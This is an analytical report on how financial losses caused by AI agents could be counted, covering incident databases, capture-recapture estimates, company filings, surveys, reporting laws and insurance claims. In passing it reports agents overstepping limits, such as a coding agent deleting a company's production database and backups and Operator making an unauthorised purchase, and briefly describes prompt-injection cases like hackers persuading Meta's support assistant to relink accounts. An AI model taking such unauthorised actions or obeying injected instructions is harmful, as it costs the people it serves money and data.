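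False declarations are harder to deal with. A signature makes it difficult to pose as a registered agent, but a missing signature doesn't prove that a person made the payment, so checking for one cannot expose a customer who falsely blames an agent. Many purchases also involve both a person and an agent. The banks' definition includes agents that find a product for the customer to approve and agents that buy without a later check. A yes-or-no flag would not distinguish between them, so a field that also recorded who gave the final approval would be better.

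Disclosure can get an agent turned away, which is the most serious problem for anyone relying on it to count losses. Amazon announced that it was blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, at about the time the banks published their paper, according to the Russian article *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (2026). If an agent that identifies itself can't buy and one that passes for a person can, customers will prefer the second. Mastercard gives a reason to disclose, warning that payments without proper agent identification are more likely to be declined or flagged as fraud. But that risk matters only if the shop or the issuer notices something odd, while a ban applies to every agent that identifies itself. More bans could therefore reduce the number of payments and losses flagged as involving an agent, while agents went on spending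 through their users' logins.

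## What incident databases capture and miss

Incident databases are public catalogues of AI failures and harms, drawn largely from news stories. When an agent pays through its user's own login, the bank and the shop may never know that an agent was involved, but the user might still tell a journalist. Every entry is supposed to involve AI, so the lack of a flag marking agent payments matters less here than in card data. However, entries rarely give a reliable figure for the loss, and most small losses are never entered.

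### How five databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to send in news articles, legal filings and social media posts. Editors then decide which describe an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database. 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its 5,866 submissions, so much of the record depends on what a small group of people read.

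The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort each group into incidents, hazards or unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 incidents and hazards in the monitor, and the OECD's search page has since shown about 17,629. The software works in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports can be counted as a second incident. The monitor also includes articles about general patterns. When the team searched it for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

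*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes AIAAIC as a manually edited collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The paper's own registry covers only events involving AI agents or similar systems. The fifth database, MIT's tracker, uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, according to the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT, 2026). It does not look for new cases, so adding the two databases together would count the same cases twice.

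| Database | How cases get in | What one entry stands for | Loss amount | Agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors submit reports and editors review them | An incident, sometimes a cluster of related ones | In the description, if anywhere | Optional labels for autonomy and causes |
| OECD monitor | Software collects and sorts news | A group of articles about an incident or hazard | In the AI-written summary, if anywhere | No explicit field |
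| AIAAIC | Editors select public sources | An incident or controversy | Not among the main fields that Kumar and colleagues list | No explicit field |
| MIT tracker | Language models classify the AI Incident Database's reports | One of that database's incidents | A severity rating | A label for whether a human or an AI was the main cause |
| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers search 17 kinds of source | An event, campaign, advisory or flaw | A loss band, usually unknown | A required field |

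The AI Incident Database counts each incident once, however much money was lost. Its *AI agent systems* page includes an unauthorised $31.43 purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent, the transfer from Grok's wallet, listed at $200,000, and a $6.34 billion breach of the crypto exchange Binance. The breach accounts for more than 99.99% of the three entries' combined value. According to its entry's title, hackers used an internal AI tool, which suggests AI-enabled crime. If they tricked an agent working for Binance, the case definition used here would include the breach. A total for the year could therefore depend almost entirely on how an investigator classifies one entry.

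The main-cause label is also less helpful than it sounds. MIT's automatic classification lists a human as the main cause of the theft from AIXBT, recorded in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1003*. That is reasonable if a hacker got into the control panel, as the maintainer said. But a model could give the same label to a case where a criminal tricked an honest user's agent, and a researcher who searched only for harm with an AI as the main cause would miss it.

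### The Agent Incident Registry

The registry is the closest thing to a list of agent failures, and its design avoids several of these problems. Kumar and colleagues searched sources including incident databases, security advisories, court records, news and research, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for pairs with the same identifiers, quotations or dates, or with similar titles, and a curator checked each possible match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. The team set aside another 52 leads that lacked a retrievable source.

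The registry records separately whether an agent acted and whether a real party suffered harm. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, therefore counts as demonstrated but not realised. The registry also records how each event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
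| Responsible disclosure, in which someone reports a flaw so that the vendor can fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

More than half of the records are disclosures and demonstrations by security researchers, and only five of those involved actual harm, so the total number of records is not a count of losses.

An agent acted in 380 of the 487 records, and 124 of those had realised harm. Even 124 overstates the number of losses caused by the agents discussed here. It includes 43 cases of physical machines controlled by non-generative AI. Of the other 81, 34 were failures with no attacker, 44 were real-world attacks and three came from disclosures or demonstrations. In some of the attacks, criminals ran the agents themselves. The harm in any of these cases could be deleted files or leaked data, with no payment involved.

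The amount of money these agents lost is unknown. The researchers searched specifically for agent failures, and their registry has a field that sorts financial losses into bands, but the sources gave the amount too rarely for the team to work out a total or even a typical loss.

Some of the labels are uncertain too. One person assigned or settled them, and a second person checked every record but could see the first person's choices, so the team could not measure how often two people would agree independently. The team marked 113 records as debatable on who or what acted. It also discloses that its employer sells security products for agents. This conflict of interest could encourage the team to make agents look dangerous, but the team warns readers not to use the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

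### Why more entries do not mean more losses

Kumar and colleagues chart their records by year but say the chart should not be read as a trend in risk. The number of records depends on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. If that site published more next year, the registry would grow even without new losses. Press attention, regulation and the number of agents in use also change from year to year. The registry has no figures for how many agents are running or what they spend, and its data for 2026 stop in early September.

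The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes the record as always a fraction of what really happens. In a later roundup, Atherton explains that part of the newest batch came from a search for older cases in Kosovo, and warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

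Changing categories can create a false trend as well. The February to April roundup lists seven cases under agents and workflow failures and five under cybersecurity. The next roundup includes cybersecurity in its agent group, which has 11 cases. The agent group therefore appears to grow by 57%, but on a roughly equal basis the number fell from 12 to 11.

### The amount recorded for Lobstar Wilde

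The OECD's monitor includes Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away all its memecoins. Its entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, gives the tokens' paper value of $441,000, about 11 times what the recipient got for them. The figure appears only in the AI-written summary. The field for the type of harm is filled in as "Economic/Property", without an amount.

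The entry's explanation is doubtful too. According to the entry, the agent misinterpreted a request for a small donation, but its developer blamed a crash after which the agent forgot what it already owned. The entry also lists consumers as the affected group, although the tokens belonged to the developer's experiment. These details, like the amount, may depend on which article the software processed.

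The AI Incident Database did not include the case among the 109 incidents it added from February to April 2026, or among the 11 cases in the next roundup's agent group. It could still add the case later, as it did with a fake video of a Croatian footballer that dates from December 2023 and was added in spring 2026.

Other amounts in the OECD's monitor are even harder to use. *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* combines breaches at Kelp DAO, Drift Protocol and Zerion into one incident and mentions more than $600 million in stolen crypto. This was AI-enabled crime, so adding it to the Lobstar Wilde loss would make agent-caused losses look more than a thousand times larger.

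Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a lower bound, because the true harm cannot be less than what someone has recorded. That works fairly well for the number of cases, once somebody has removed duplicates and checked that each case fits the definition. It fails for money because the recorded loss can be higher than the real one if an entry gives a paper value, ignores a refund or includes losses from somebody else's crime.

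### Six filters between a loss and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. The table applies them to two invented cases. In the first, an agent buys a $60 printer cartridge that does not fit. In the second, an agent with a popular X account sends a stranger tokens with a paper value of $400,000.

| Filter | $60 cartridge | $400,000 in tokens |
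|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** someone can notice the harm | The customer notices when the cartridge doesn't fit | The owner or a trader sees the wallet empty |
| **Attribution:** someone recognises an AI failure | The customer may blame the shop or their own instructions | Followers know that an agent runs the wallet, though some suspect a stunt |
| **Recording:** a record exists and survives | The shop records a return, but the agent's log may be gone within weeks | The transfer stays on-chain, but posts that explain it can disappear |
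| **Disclosure:** the record reaches someone who reports it | The customer asks for a refund and tells nobody else | The recipient, traders and the developer all post about it |
| **Capture:** a database picks up the report | There is usually no report to pick up | Several news sites cover it, but an editor may still miss it |
| **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition | It would probably fit as harm to property | It fits as harm to property |

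The cartridge would probably fail at attribution or disclosure, so an editor would never get to judge whether it was in scope. The token transfer passes easily because the agent is famous. A private company that lost as much might tell nobody, in which case its loss would also be missing from the databases.

Incident databases do sometimes record small losses. The victim of the $31.43 Operator purchase was Geoffrey Fowler, a technology journalist, and the database's entry is based on a single report. Fowler could publish the story himself, but most people who lose $31 would have to persuade someone else to cover it. The entry shows that such purchases happen, but not how common they are.

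The chances of passing each filter also multiply. If half of all cases passed each of the six filters, only one in 64, or 1.6%, would reach a database. If 90% passed each filter, 53% would. Nobody has measured these chances for agent-caused losses, and they surely differ between a shopper and a crypto celebrity. Changing one filter can still greatly change the number of recorded cases. If an agent's provider added a button for reporting bad purchases and published the reports, the number of entries could double even as the agent made fewer mistakes.

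### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases appear on neither of two lists. Biologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to correct counts of disease.

Suppose list A has 60 agent-caused losses, list B has 40, and 20 appear on both. List A contains half of the losses on list B. If the losses on list B are typical of all losses, list A should contain about half of all losses, which makes the total about 120. In general, the estimate is the size of list A times the size of list B, divided by the overlap. The two lists contain 80 different losses, so about 40 are missing from both.

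The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a loss more or less likely to be on the other, that every loss has some chance of appearing, and that the investigator can match entries correctly. News-based databases fail the first two conditions. For example, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) both cover the same accident at a software company. This overlap probably reflects how widely the press covered the accident more than how complete either list is.

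Suppose there are 1,000 losses, of which 100 are reported in the news. List A includes 60 of those 100, and list B includes 40. If being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, about 24 losses will be on both. Multiplying the sizes of the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 100 losses, which is correct for losses in the news but omits the other 900. The lists contain 76 different losses between them, so an investigator would conclude that 24 are missing when the real number is 924.

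The estimate gets worse if the most dramatic stories are more likely to appear on both lists. An overlap of 32 would give an estimate of 75 cases, fewer than the number in the news. In the extreme case, every incident on MIT's tracker comes from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would suggest that no cases are missing. The Agent Incident Registry also used other incident databases as a source, which accounts for part of its overlap with them.

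Duplicates push the estimate the other way. In the first example, suppose list B's software split some events and created 20 extra entries that nobody matched to list A. List B would then seem to have 60 losses, and the estimate would rise from 120 to 180. An investigator can't rely on the two kinds of error to cancel out.

The method would work better with lists of losses collected in different ways. For example, a card issuer could compare its customers' complaints about agents with a random survey of the same customers. Some people might still neither complain nor admit the loss in the survey, but the survey would reach people whose $60 purchase never made the news.

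### What the OECD's common reporting framework would add

In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework for AI incidents, which Kumar and colleagues mention alongside the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards. A shared format would make databases much easier to compare. If every database recorded the date, system and victim in the same way, software could match the two PocketOS entries and merge duplicates without relying on headlines. Researchers could also distinguish a loss of zero from an unreported loss.

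To be useful for counting agent-caused losses, the format should supplement a general field for economic harm with fields for the gross loss, the amount recovered and the date of that figure, how the reporter valued any tokens, and whether an agent made the payment. For Lobstar Wilde, an editor could then enter both the paper value and the sale proceeds, and label them correctly.

But a better form does not give anyone a reason to fill it in. The customer with the wrong cartridge would still just ask for a refund, and a company whose agent had paid a false invoice would still prefer to keep quiet unless the law required a report. The framework would therefore help record and match known cases far more than it would reveal unknown ones.

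## What companies disclose and what the law makes them report

A company usually has better records of its own agents' losses than any incident database, but it seldom has to publish them. Ordinary accounts have no line for agents' mistakes. When a customer service agent wrongly refunds $200, revenue falls as it would with any other refund. If an agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier cannot return the money, the company writes off the second payment. The $2,500 that a contractor charges to restore files an agent deleted is an IT cost, and a $500 payment to a criminal's address is a fraud loss. Each entry is correct, but a year later the company's finance staff might struggle to find the four cases.

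### When a company has to mention a loss

Accounting rules require separate detail only about material items, those large or unusual enough to affect the decisions of people who read the accounts. Under international standards, a company must disclose the nature and amount of a material expense. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, though a smaller item can be material for other reasons, such as turning a profit into a loss. A loss of $2 million is 10% of profit for a company that earns $20 million, and 0.2% for one that earns $1 billion. The smaller company would probably have to disclose the loss, but could describe it as "refunds to customers" without saying that an AI agent made the mistake.

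US securities law also requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors about their material risks, including those from AI. They must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This reporting duty could apply when a criminal tricks an agent, but probably not when an agent makes a mistake on its own.

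Companies face limited legal risk for saying nothing. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, explain that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under one of the main US anti-fraud rules, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. A company faces more legal risk if it calls a risk hypothetical after it has already happened. The SEC settled such charges with Altaba (formerly Yahoo), Facebook and Pearson. So a company that warns investors its agents "may" lose money has some reason to disclose losses that have already occurred.

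### Matching 1,901 incidents to company filings

Allmendinger and colleagues tested how often companies warn investors about the kinds of AI failure that later occur. They collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. Language models identified the companies that provided or used the AI in each incident and assigned the incident one of 24 risk types, such as "lack of robustness". The models then searched 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies for passages about AI and sorted these into the same risk types. A human checker's results closely matched the models' results on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

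For 1,901 incidents, the team had a company's filings from before and after the incident. They checked whether the filing in force at the time named that type of risk, and whether the next filing did.

| Where the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident ("covered") | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after ("missed") | 950 | 50.0% |

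An incident can count as covered even if the company's filing contains only a general warning, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed". When the team examined 94 covered incidents, one of the two AI coders found that 46 matched a passage about the same kind of system, 43 matched only a general warning and five did not match at all. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings.

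In one covered case, in April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take over the accounts and offer some for sale. Meta had already warned in its January annual report of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". In its next quarterly report, 13 days after the attack began, Meta extended the warning to people who use agents. But as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, it did not acknowledge that the risk had become real.

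Companies that only use AI disclose less about its risks than companies that supply it. Companies' filings had named the type of risk before the incident in 58% of cases where the company supplied the system, but in only 24% of cases where it just used one. This matters for agent losses because many of the shops and banks that lose money will be using an agent that someone else built.

The share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies' own failures explain little of this drop. The team counted 972 times a company began to disclose a risk type, and only 6% came within a year after the company had an incident of that type. Companies mostly added warnings at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. If more filings mention agents next year, the reason may again be wider concern about the technology rather than the companies' own losses.

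The study's most important limit for counting losses is that it tracks disclosures, not costs. An incident missing from the filings may have cost the company nothing, or it may have cost money that the company never disclosed. The incidents also come from databases that rely on the news, so a loss that stayed inside a company is missing from both the databases and the filings. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. The results therefore don't mean that filings cover half of the money lost through agents.

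### Surveys that put a price on AI losses

Companies might report losses in an anonymous survey that they would never put in a filing. Three of the surveys with large dollar figures come from the consulting firm EY (press release, 2025), the fraud-prevention company Darwinium (*Navigating Agentic Commerce*, 2026), and WitnessAI (2026), which sells AI security. Two more have questions about agents in particular: a Cloud Security Alliance survey, described in The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, and one in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026).

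| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor | What it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 975 senior executives in 21 countries, at firms with revenue over $1 billion | EY | Losses from "AI-related risks" | 99% lost money, on average $4.4 million |
| Darwinium | 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the US and UK | Darwinium | AI-enabled fraud | Average loss of $4.5 million a year |
| WitnessAI | 300 decision-makers at firms with at least 1,000 staff | WitnessAI | AI-related incidents | 43% had costs of $2 million or more in a year |
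| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | Incidents involving agents | 35% of those with incidents reported financial losses |
| Economist Enterprise | More than 800 business decision-makers, all at firms that use agents | Rubrik | Disruptive incidents involving agents | 98% had experienced one |

Companies that worry about AI are more likely to buy the sponsors' services, so the sponsors have a reason to choose broad questions. The answers may still be accurate, but neither EY's press release nor Darwinium's summary gives the wording of its question about losses, so readers have to infer what respondents counted.

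EY's respondents apparently counted many kinds of loss. The most common risks were breaking AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports that 52% of the 100 British firms in the sample mentioned high energy use. The $4.4 million could therefore include both the cost of an agent's mistaken order and the cost of electricity.

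EY calls the average a conservative estimate and groups firms by whether they lost up to $1 million or more than $10 million. This suggests that executives chose from ranges instead of giving exact amounts. If so, the average depends on the value EY assigned to each range. Suppose 36 of 100 firms lost up to $1 million, 54 lost between $1 million and $10 million, and 10 lost more. Using the midpoints of the two lower ranges and $10 million for the highest, the average is $4.15 million. Using $20 million for the highest range raises the average to $5.15 million. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* also gives a total of $4.3 billion, which is roughly the average multiplied by the 975 respondents, not an estimate for the whole economy.

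Darwinium's survey puts the average loss to AI-assisted fraud at $4.5 million, but The Paypers reports that 52% of respondents could not explicitly track or label such fraud. Many of the answers must therefore be guesses, and the guesses could easily outweigh the recorded losses. If the 48% who could track it had lost an average of $1 million each, the others would have had to guess about $7.7 million each to produce the overall average. Even accurate answers would measure what criminals stole with AI, not what the companies' own agents lost. The survey is better evidence of what fraud managers believe, and 75% of them think that more than a quarter of the fraud attempts they face involve AI.

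The survey dates are uncertain too. Darwinium's page dates its survey to early 2025, while Digital Transactions' *Businesses Are Struggling to Combat AI-based Fraud, a Study Finds* (2026) gives February, apparently of 2026, so anyone using Darwinium's figure in a trend could put it in the wrong year. EY's press release gives both July to August and August to September 2025, but a difference of one month hardly matters.

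The Cloud Security Alliance survey comes closest to measuring the losses this report covers. Nearly two-thirds of its respondents had incidents involving agents, and 35% of those reported financial losses, or about 23% of all respondents. But a financial loss could include the cost of an investigation as well as a mistaken payment, and the published results give no amounts. Economist Enterprise's figure of 98% is far higher than two-thirds, although the two surveys took place within months of each other. Economist Enterprise included only firms that already used agents, and the two surveys may have defined incidents differently. WitnessAI describes its $2 million figure as the cost of "AI-related security incidents" in one place and of "all AI-related incidents" in another, and those costs could differ considerably.

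In a more useful survey, respondents would report whether an agent acting for their company had made a payment, refund or order in the past 12 months that it should not have made. They would also report how much money left the company, how much it recovered, and whether they had checked its records. If the same firms answered the same questions every year, changes in the reported losses would be informative even if the totals were too low.

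### What the reporting laws would make of a $2 million loss

Laws that require incident reports could fill some of the gap, because a company can't ignore them as it can a survey. Suppose a European bank, also listed in New York, runs an agent that pays customers' bills. The agent pays one $50 bill twice for each of 40,000 customers. The bank refunds the customers and never recovers the $2 million.

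| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of rules protecting fundamental rights | Usually 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | Critical safety incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage | 15 days |
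| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier AI models | Critical safety incidents, again with a $1 billion threshold for property damage | 72 hours |
| The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, payment companies and other financial firms | Major technology incidents that affect a critical service and usually pass at least two thresholds, such as €100,000 in costs | 4 hours after the firm classes the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it learns of it |

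Neither California's nor New York's law would apply, since the bank does not develop frontier models. Even if a frontier developer had run the agent, the loss would be only 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold. Mengesha and colleagues describe the two laws as limited to a handful of developers and to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires individual reports to be made public. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but these would not include ordinary agent losses.

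The bank's agent probably does not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because paying bills is not on the act's list of high-risk uses. Leaseurope's *New application dates* explains that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud.

Suppose instead that the agent assessed borrowers and its mistakes cost 40,000 of them $50 each. The system would then be high-risk, and the question would be whether the borrowers suffered serious harm to property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that damage is serious if someone can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and that the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. That test works for a car but not for money, which has no purchase price. The draft also tells providers to consider the scale of the harm, its monetary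 value and its effect on people's livelihoods. It sets no threshold amount, so a provider could argue that losing $50 changes nobody's livelihood, and an authority could reply that the $2 million total is large.

The duty will also have little effect for another year. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its requirements for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and that systems already on the market by then fall under them only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The delay formally covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the reporting duty is elsewhere in the act. But those sections contain the rule that decides which systems are high-risk, so there is probably nothing to report until that rule applies.

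Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which the EU did not delay, according to the National Law Review. This duty might cover the company that supplied the bank's model, but that company may never learn that the payments were duplicates. A company that makes both a model and a high-risk system built on it must now generally report to the AI Office, which forwards the information to a national authority. Neither procedure requires the authorities to tell the public about an individual case.

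**DORA** is the most likely of the four laws to produce a report, although it was not written for AI. The bank's $2 million in refunds far exceeds the €100,000 threshold for costs. To count as major, the incident would normally have to pass a second threshold. It could do so if the 40,000 customers are more than 10% of those who use the service, if they live in at least two EU countries, or if many of them complain. If the customers had borne the loss, the bank might not have reached the cost threshold.

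A wrong payment may not count as a technology incident under DORA, whose definition requires an event that compromises the security of the firm's network and information systems. A criminal who tricks the agent arguably causes such an event. An agent that misreads a due date while every system runs normally may not, and the bank could treat the loss as an ordinary processing error. Two banks with the same loss could reasonably classify it differently.

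If the bank does report, the details go to its financial supervisor. The standard form sorts root causes into malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human error and external events, so an agent's mistake could be put in the same category as a broken server. European supervisors publish yearly figures on major incidents, but only anonymised and aggregated. However, DORA also requires a firm to tell its clients promptly about a major incident that affects their financial interests.

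The bank's investors would probably hear nothing, because $2 million is immaterial to a large bank. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, including "errors requiring widespread customer remediation". Refunds to 40,000 people would seem to fit. But the SEC has so far declined to adopt AI-specific rules, and if it kept size as the main test, the bank could still leave the loss out. The public would be more likely to learn of it from a customer who passed the bank's message to a journalist.

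## What insurance claims could show

A company has little reason to tell investors that its agent paid the wrong supplier, but it may well tell its insurer, because it wants the money back. It then has to prove the loss to the insurer's adjuster, who checks whether the policy covers what happened and works out how much the company lost. The adjuster can ask for invoices, bank records and the agent's logs, which the editor of an incident database seldom sees. The insurer also knows how many customers hold the same policy, including those who lost nothing.

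Adjusters have limited interest in what caused a loss. If the insurer would pay whether the agent misread an invoice or the underlying model invented a figure, the adjuster doesn't need to find out which happened. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect few claims to be large enough to justify steps such as rerunning the agent's prompts on the model alone.

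### Frequency and severity

Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of policies in force. Severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the two gives the average loss per policy.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Claims | 50 | 120 |
| Total cost | $2 million | $3.6 million |
| Frequency | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Severity | $40,000 | $30,000 |
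| Loss per policy | $200 | $120 |

Here the number of claims more than doubles and the total cost rises by 80%, but the average loss per policy falls by 40%. A newspaper with only the first two rows could report a crisis.

In real claims, too, severity can change while the number of claims stays about the same. Allianz Commercial (2025), a large business insurer, received around 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier, but their severity fell by more than 50%. Allianz uses "frequency" to mean the number of claims, not the number per policy, so anyone comparing insurers should check how each one defines the word.

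The number of policies is a rough measure of exposure, because a firm may test one agent this year and let it pay every bill the next under the same policy. Trout and colleagues therefore want premiums to reflect how much a customer uses AI. If insurers collected data on use, they could also calculate losses relative to it.

### One loss under four policies

Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs an agent that pays its clients' suppliers. A criminal emails a fake invoice, the agent pays $300,000 of a client's money to the criminal's account, and the client demands it back from the firm. The table shows what would probably happen under four common types of policy, though a policy's exact wording could change the outcome.

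| Policy | Could the firm claim? | Likely cause on file |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, mainly for hacks and system failures | Uncertain, unless the policy includes payment fraud | Payment fraud |
| Crime, for theft and fraud | Possibly, but the wording may require that the criminal deceived an employee | Social engineering |
| Professional liability, for clients' claims about poor work | Probably, unless the policy excludes AI or lost client money | Professional negligence |
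| General liability, mainly for injuries and damage to other people's property | Probably not, since lost money is usually neither | None |

None of these causes mentions an agent. It is uncertain whether the cyber policy would pay, because most such policies are written for losses from a security event, such as unauthorised access, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. But the bookkeeping firm had given its agent access to the account, and the criminal only sent an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in the PocketOS accident, in which a coding agent with valid credentials deleted a company's databases.

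If the agent had instead paid a genuine supplier twice and the supplier had gone bankrupt, there would be no crime, so the firm would probably turn to its professional liability policy. Two losses caused by the same agent could therefore end up in different departments of the same insurer, or with different insurers.

### Silent cover

Many policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, so they may cover losses that AI causes. Insurers call this silent cover. It can be good for the customer, but the claims are not labelled as AI losses. The insurer has not priced the risk separately, and the claims department may have no code for it.

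Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. This can only be a rough estimate, because insurers mostly don't record this exposure. The lead author also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures agents. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry call the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI policies.

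Separate evidence that the labels are missing comes from a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting businesses in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The association surveyed its members because it had no claims data on AI. It received 144 responses, and many respondents found the questions difficult. Insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI, and they collected little information about it when they sold a policy. Underwriters did not necessarily see AI mistakes in professional work as a new risk, since relying on AI can resemble relying on junior staff. That may be a sensible way to decide what a policy covers, but it gives claims handlers no reason to record that AI made the mistake.

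An insurer could use a language model to search its old claim files for mentions of AI agents. The search would find only cases in which somebody had noted the agent's role, and the insurer would have to exclude mentions of human insurance agents.

### Exclusions in 2026

Insurers have begun to end silent cover, often by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many US insurers use. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them:

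- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as defamation
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work

These forms matter little for counting the money that agents lose, though they have received much of the attention. CG 35 08, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to "bodily injury" or "property damage", and the $300,000 payment is probably neither. Even without the exclusion, general liability insurance would rarely have covered such a payment.

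The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for liability policies covering directors and officers, professional errors, and the management of benefit plans. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as excluding "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". If the bookkeeping firm's professional liability policy included that wording, the firm would probably lose its best chance of payment.

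It is unclear how many policies now contain exclusions. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Trout and colleagues say US regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' AI exclusion forms. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports an approval rate of over 41% and a rejection rate of less than 1%. The two figures may cover different dates or sets of forms, and many filings in the second may still have been pending. In any case, an insurer doesn't have to put an approved form in every policy.

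Some cyber insurers, by contrast, explicitly cover some losses involving AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes additions to cyber policies confirming that a security failure still counts as a security failure when AI causes it, and that deepfake instructions can trigger cover for payment fraud. The cover for AI often has a low cap, such as $500,000 within a $5 million policy. If an agent lost $2 million under that cap, the insurer's payment would account for at most a quarter of the loss.

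### Policies written for AI agents

Other insurers sell separate policies for AI. In January 2026, Armilla AI (2026), which sells cover backed by Lloyd's, raised its policy limit to $25 million per organisation. The policy lists "AI Agent Failures" as a type of claim, including failures caused by incorrect decisions and improper use of tools. This is close to the label needed to count losses caused by agents, although it could also include claims in which no agent moved any money.

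Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized US businesses will be available from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy bases its coverage on a defined "AI Incident" and may cover misdirected transactions and runaway charges for using AI. A separate claims total for misdirected transactions would be especially useful.

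When a loss involves both a hack and an agent's mistake, two insurers may each pay part of it. In *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026), the two companies describe a combined product with preset rules for dividing such a loss between cyber, technology and AI cover. The rules should reduce disputes, but a researcher would still need to match the claims to avoid counting one loss twice.

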